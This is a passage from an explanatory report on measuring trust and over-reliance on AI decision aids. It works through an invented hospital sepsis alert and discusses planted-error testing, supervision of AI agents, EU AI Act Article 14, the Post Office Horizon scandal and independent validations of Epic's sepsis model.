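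4. Test the nurses on a fresh set of cases that includes old errors, new errors and right advice, and record their answers before and after they see it.
5. Compare the results with limits set in advance, and retrain the nurses or return to the old version if necessary.

The purchase contract should require the maker to announce every change to the model, including small ones. If the contract doesn't, the hospital could run the same 100 cases through the alert each week and look for changed answers.

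Suppose each of the 50 nurses answers four questions with wrong advice before the update and four different ones after. They follow 15% of the wrong advice the first time and 26% the second. With 200 answers each time, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although four answers from one nurse are less informative than one answer from each of four nurses.

### Planting errors fairly

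Planting an error means the correct answer is known, which avoids the problem of patients whose true outcome nobody learns. Airport security already uses planted cases, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

Testing nurses with false warnings on a hospital ward takes them away from real patients. Hiding a true warning to see whether they notice could kill someone, so the hospital should never do it. It should instead plant errors in training exercises with past or fictitious patients. Nurses will probably be more alert in an exercise, so the hospital will tend to underestimate how often they accept wrong advice on the ward.

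Managers should tell staff that some cases are planted as tests, without saying which, and explain the answers soon after each test. They should see only group results, for the same reasons that they shouldn't use the override log in appraisals. Someone independent of the project should be able to stop it.

Researchers often deceive participants more than this. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed uses for a paperclip with an AI's suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible. The researchers didn't tell participants this beforehand, but paid everyone the full bonus afterwards. That made up for the financial harm, but a hospital can't make up for harm to a patient in the same way if a fake warning kept the nurse busy.

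The same study shows how hard it can be to write a planted error that is clearly wrong. Its list of impossible uses includes weighing down paper and picking a deadbolt lock, which some people might reasonably argue are possible. The hospital should have two clinicians agree that the planted advice is wrong before it labels anyone over-reliant for accepting it.

### Operators who supervise agents

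An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records and sending messages, so its operator has no single recommendation to accept. Suppose the hospital in the example replaces the alert with an agent that orders blood tests, changes how often nurses take readings and messages doctors. In one shift, the agent carries out 20 tasks of 15 actions each, and 6 of the 300 actions are wrong. The supervising nurse stops 10 actions, including 3 of the 6 wrong ones.

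| Measure | Does it still apply? | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, switching and weight of advice | Only where the agent stops to propose an action | None |
| Over-reliance | Yes: wrong actions allowed / all wrong actions | 3/6 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | Yes: right actions stopped / all right actions | 7/294 = 2% |
| Checking | Yes: actions inspected before they take effect / all actions | Needs a separate record |
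| Delegation | Yes: tasks given to the agent / tasks it could do | Needs a separate record |

The error rate depends on whether the hospital counts actions or tasks. The agent got 98% of its actions right, but if the six errors fell in six different tasks, 30% of the tasks contained one. The hospital should record how serious each error was and whether anyone could undo it. A duplicate blood test is a nuisance, while a cancelled one may delay treatment. Counting actions also misses anything the agent should have done but didn't, such as calling a doctor, so reviewers have to compare each finished task with what the patient needed.

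*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui et al., 2025) describes a planned experiment on delegation. Players of a sorting game continuously decide how much of the work to give a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of it, and they rate their trust as they play. The share they delegate would measure their reliance from 0 to 100%. However, the robot misses pieces but never sorts one wrongly, so the measure wouldn't show whether players catch bad actions. A busy nurse may also delegate a task to an agent because she has no time to do it, regardless of how much she trusts the agent.

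Planting errors is a good way to measure over-reliance on agents, because researchers can count the errors that operators catch even when a task has no single right answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) scored over-reliance in 77 people by whether they noticed errors planted in a language model's output. It also linked the scores to patterns in how people interacted with the model.

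Reading an agent's reasoning may be a poor way to supervise it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in a model's written reasoning found it long and repetitive, and lost track when the model corrected itself. Some checked the initial plan and others the main assumptions. The study was small and did not look at agents at work, but an agent that takes 300 actions a shift could produce more text than a nurse can read. The hospital might do better to require her approval for the few actions that can't be undone, and have someone check a random sample of the rest.

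### Leaving the operator out

If a system alone does better than an operator using it, the operator seems to make decisions worse. In the invented study of 200 past cases, the alert alone was right in 80% and the nurses using it were right in 78%. Letting the alert decide would improve accuracy and save the nurses' time. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about the experiments in their 2024 review.

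A common reply is that patients need a person who can explain the decision and answer for it, since a machine, as Ryan argues, can't bear responsibility. But that person could be the manager who chose the system. A nurse who has ten seconds to approve each decision may take the blame without having had real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

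The other main reply is that an average over 200 ordinary cases doesn't account for rare failures, such as a faulty update that makes the alert report that every patient is well. Preventing one such day could outweigh the 2 percentage points lost by involving the nurses on ordinary days. But the nurses would have to notice the failure, and research on complacency suggests that people are bad at catching the rare failures of a reliable machine. The hospital can test this with simulated breakdowns. If nurses catch 18 of 20, they are a useful safeguard, but if they catch only 2, a simple program that sounds an alarm when a ward has had no warnings for a day would probably be better.

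The hospital could also set a fixed rule that nurses follow the alert when a patient's readings are up to date and decide for themselves when the readings are late. As calculated earlier, this rule would have made 85% of the 200 decisions right, and nobody would have to judge in the moment whether to trust the advice. The hospital would need to test the rule on new cases, because it found the pattern in these 200. The nurses would also need to keep practising enough to decide well.

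### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on. Like the Act's rules on data, these duties don't apply yet.

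Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It does for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the invented alert, Article 14 might therefore allow a rule that let the software settle some cases if a competent person could monitor and stop the software, though laws on medical care could still forbid such a rule.

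Romeo and Conti, citing legal scholars, say that the Act doesn't adequately address automation bias. Its demand for awareness of the bias is modest. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert had insisted they wouldn't, and a nurse may know about the bias but have no time to check the advice. Article 14 doesn't limit how much wrong advice operators may accept or require any test of how much they accept. A maker could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and argue that it had complied. A hospital could find out whether the warning changed anything by planting errors in exercises.

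## Reading the three measurements together

Once a hospital has surveyed residents, audited its data and tested its nurses, its board may ask for a single trust score. In the invented hospital, 34% of residents trust the alert, the managers expected 98% of records to be complete and on time, and the nurses' average rating of 5.1 out of 7 converts to 68 out of 100. These three numbers average 67.

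If a poster campaign raises residents' trust to 50%, the score rises to 72 even though the alert has not changed. If the managers instead read the audit and learn that only 93% of records are complete and on time, the score falls to 65, although their trust now matches the data. A manager whose bonus depended on the score would have an incentive to run the poster campaign and cancel the audit.

Combining the three measurements into one score is misleading because more trust isn't always better, and because the score mixes a share of people, a share of records and a converted rating. Averaging the gaps between trust and trustworthiness would also mislead, since one group's excessive trust would cancel out another's excessive doubt.

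It is more useful to give each result its own row, with the belief next to the fact it should match. Each row also needs a sample size, a date and the software version, because a survey done before an update and a test done after it cover different versions of the alert. Some rows will have no matching fact. For example, the share of residents who trust the alert isn't an estimate of its accuracy, so the hospital should leave the fact cell in that row empty. The board can also compare rows to see where two groups disagree about the same data.

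### When a company believed its data over its operators

The British Post Office and the postmasters who ran branches under contract disagreed for about 20 years about data from Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon was not AI and gave no advice, but the Post Office relied on its figures to hold postmasters liable for apparent losses.

In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's introduction in 1999 that it could show false gains and losses. The chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew this or should have known it, though he has left his account of the evidence to a later volume. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as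 Horizon arrived, and the Post Office was still rejecting their complaints after members of Parliament had taken them up.

Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 faced prosecution but were not convicted, and the Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters. About 10,000 people were eligible for redress when the volume appeared in July 2025. The families of 13 people who died by suicide attribute the deaths to Horizon. Williams could not make a definitive finding about all 13, but he considers a connection a real possibility.

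The Post Office's response to shortfalls may have made its data seem more reliable than it was. Postmasters whom it suspended and later reinstated usually accepted liability for the missing money. Williams also heard that some of those charged may have pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding prison. Someone at head office who saw only the repayments and guilty pleas could easily have taken them as confirmation that the losses were real.

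If anyone had surveyed both groups, their average trust in Horizon might have looked unremarkable, but the disagreement between them was the reason to investigate. Postmasters knew what had happened in their branches, and each complaint gave the Post Office specific accounts to check.

A company that has lost confidence in one version of a system still has to test the next. The Post Office replaced Horizon with new versions in 2010 and 2017. Williams began the inquiry assuming that the 2017 version was more robust, but evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters who use it has made him less sure.

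English courts also trusted computers by default, under a legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate. BCS (2025), a British professional body for computing, is among the organisations that have called for a review of the presumption, and the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025. The Horizon inquiry has yet to publish its final report. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that investigators are still preparing files for prosecutors to consider.

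### When hospitals relied on a maker's figures

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, is much closer to the invented alert. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, which must have reassured hospitals deciding whether to use it.

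*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported.

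At the alert threshold tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would catch about 23 of them, miss the other 47 and raise roughly 160 false alarms. Of the hospitalisations it didn't flag, 95% were free of sepsis, which is only slightly higher than the 93% for all hospitalisations.

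In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that the analysis behind Epic's figures was sound but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital reading a maker's accuracy figure therefore needs to know what the maker counted as the correct answer.

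A hospital also could not rely on another hospital's test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the first version's poor results, including the billing codes and the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so an alert that depends on the order may give them no new information.

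Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. They set each system's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

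| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four systems, where the first had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own figures for the second version, from 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what the independent researchers found, so a hospital that trusted Epic this time would have been about right.

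Even at the best of the four systems, about three in four encounters the model flagged didn't involve sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than at Oregon, partly because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

The last column of the table matters most for data quality. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless the hospital has a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the other 70, or 42 of the full 100.

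The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They didn't study whether the model saved lives.

In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Neither study by Wong and colleagues measured trust, so we don't know whether managers who kept the first version trusted it, hadn't heard about the tests or hadn't got round to replacing it. According to the 2026 study, health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

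### How one party's trust affects another's

The three levels could affect one another in a chain. Operators who fear blame may record less or record late, which makes the company's data worse. Worse data leads to worse advice, and a visible failure may reduce public trust. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

The link from data to advice has the best evidence. Without a blood count, the sepsis model can't give a reliable score in the first hour, and establishing this doesn't require an opinion survey. There is less direct evidence that poor definitions in the training data made the first version worse, because the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

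Fear of blame plausibly makes data worse, but the size of the effect is unknown. The airlines and pilots' associations that wanted flight data protected threatened to stop taking part, but that doesn't show how many records go missing when protection is weak. The Horizon case doesn't show this either, because its errors came from the software. Fear could have helped hide those errors if postmasters repaid money they didn't owe, but the inquiry's first volume doesn't measure how often that happened.

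Whether a failure changes public opinion depends on publicity. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, the affair became widely known after more than 10 million people watched a television drama about it in the first week of January 2024. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the drama triggered public anger, and that the police set up a national investigation that May. These are journalists' accounts rather than measurements of trust before and after, but they show how slowly public opinion can respond to a failure. Postmasters had been complaining for more than 20 years, and had won in the High Court in 2019, before the drama aired. A survey of public trust in 2010 would probably have given the Post Office no warning.

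An organisation can also lose information when the people it deals with distrust it. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the government has quashed 611 convictions and paid claimants about £1.44 billion. But 174 people haven't answered official letters asking for information that would help decide whether their convictions should stand. A lawyer for claimants suggested that many are unable to deal with the letters because of trauma, fear and mistrust. He is well placed to know, but he speaks for one side and nobody has surveyed the 174.

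### How caveats disappear on the way to an executive

Even when operators report a problem, the warning may not reach the person who makes the decision. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, proposes a theory of how this happens. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Each may do a reasonable job, but a condition or doubt that mattered to the decision can disappear along the way. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition".

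In Hill's example, an analyst has moderate confidence that one option is best, provided that demand stays high enough and a particular supplier remains available. By the time the advice reaches the executive, it has become a statement that the option is optimal according to the analysis. Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between what the executive needs to know to justify the decision and what she can still find out, understand and challenge.

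In the invented hospital, a surgical nurse might report that her ward had only 12 warnings this week, but that a quarter of the readings came in late, so the number of patients in trouble is probably higher than that. An analyst puts the 12 in a spreadsheet and her explanation in a footnote. Even though the 12 is correct and nobody has lied, a language model could then summarise the spreadsheet as showing that the ward was quiet, and an executive could move one of its nurses elsewhere.

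A one-line summary can keep the words "but a quarter of readings were late", and a 60-page report can bury them, so shorter documents aren't necessarily the problem. Hill also accepts that caveats went missing long before AI, but argues that AI may make the problem worse by producing more complete-looking summaries, faster.

Hill acknowledges that this is a theory, and he collected no data. He concedes that if his two concepts predict nothing beyond what existing ideas explain, his work is a useful synthesis rather than a new theory. He suggests that researchers compare successive drafts of a recommendation to see which caveats survive, then ask the executive to name the main grounds for the decision and its limitations. They could also give two groups of executives the same analysis, one with the caveats and one without. A fair test would include summaries written by people, so that researchers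 could tell whether AI made any difference.

Horizon is a poor example of the process Hill describes, in which warnings fade as they pass from one document to the next. Postmasters repeated their warnings for years, and the Post Office rejected them. Hill allows for this when he notes that executives may suppress challenges to a decision they prefer. Better summaries would do little to prevent such suppression.

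Adding another signature would not help much either. Hill predicts that human approval reduces the risk of unaccountable decisions less than giving the approver the missing information and the power to act on it. The hospital could try this cheaply by printing the share of late readings beside each ward's weekly count, so that anyone summarizing the figures would have to choose to separate them.

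### What the invented hospital should fix first

The table lists the hospital's five results. The survey about the log used a larger version of the hospital, so only the shares are comparable.

| Who trusts what | What they think or do | What the hospital found when it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: the alert | 34% trust it, while 58% trust the hospital | No matching figure |
| Managers: the weekly counts | They expected 2 records in 100 to have a late or missing value | 7 in 100 overall, and 25 in 100 on the surgical ward |
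| Nurses: the hospital's use of the log | 40% expect it to count in their appraisals | 3 of 60 appraisals mentioned overrides |
| Nurses: the alert | They rate it 5.1 out of 7 and think 76 warnings in 100 are right | 65 in 100 are right since the update |
| Nurses: reliance on the alert's advice | They switched to its answer in 62.5% of cases where only it was right, and in 50% where only they were | They were right in 78% of cases, and the alert alone in 80% |

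Two repairs are quick enough that the hospital doesn't have to choose between them and the others. It can ask the maker to restore the version of the alert that was right 80 times in 100, and order managers to stop using the log in appraisals.

The late readings on the surgical ward should come first among the problems that take substantial work to fix. Patients there are already going without warnings, and the ward may lose nurses because its counts look low. Restoring the old version won't help, because it depends on the same readings.

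Late readings also explain part of the last row. When the nurses and the alert disagreed, the alert was right in only 8 of the 26 cases with late readings. If it had done as well as it did with up-to-date readings, it would have been right in about 21. That estimate is probably too high, since readings may be late most often for the sickest patients, whose cases could be harder to judge anyway. But if the hospital trains nurses to spot the alert's errors before it fixes the late readings, they will learn a pattern of errors that it is about to change.

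The hospital should therefore give the surgical ward enough staff to enter readings on time, and stop using that ward's counts to move nurses until a new audit shows the counts are sound. In the meantime, it can tell nurses to rely on their own judgement when a reading is late. The hospital can wait to try to raise residents' trust in the alert, because their doubts may be reasonable and it will have better news for them once the alert works on every ward.

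The times when nurses entered past readings could reverse this order. Suppose they show that 5% of the surgical ward's records had late or missing values before the log began to record nurses' names, and that the share rose to 25% within weeks, with no change in staffing or patient numbers. Nurses might then be holding back readings until they had examined the patient, to avoid setting off a warning they could respond to wrongly. Adding staff would do little to fix that. The hospital would first have to address the nurses' fear of the log. An order to managers would not be enough, because some nurses already expect managers to ignore the written policy. The hospital would need to give control of the log to someone the nurses trust, then check whether readings started to arrive on time.
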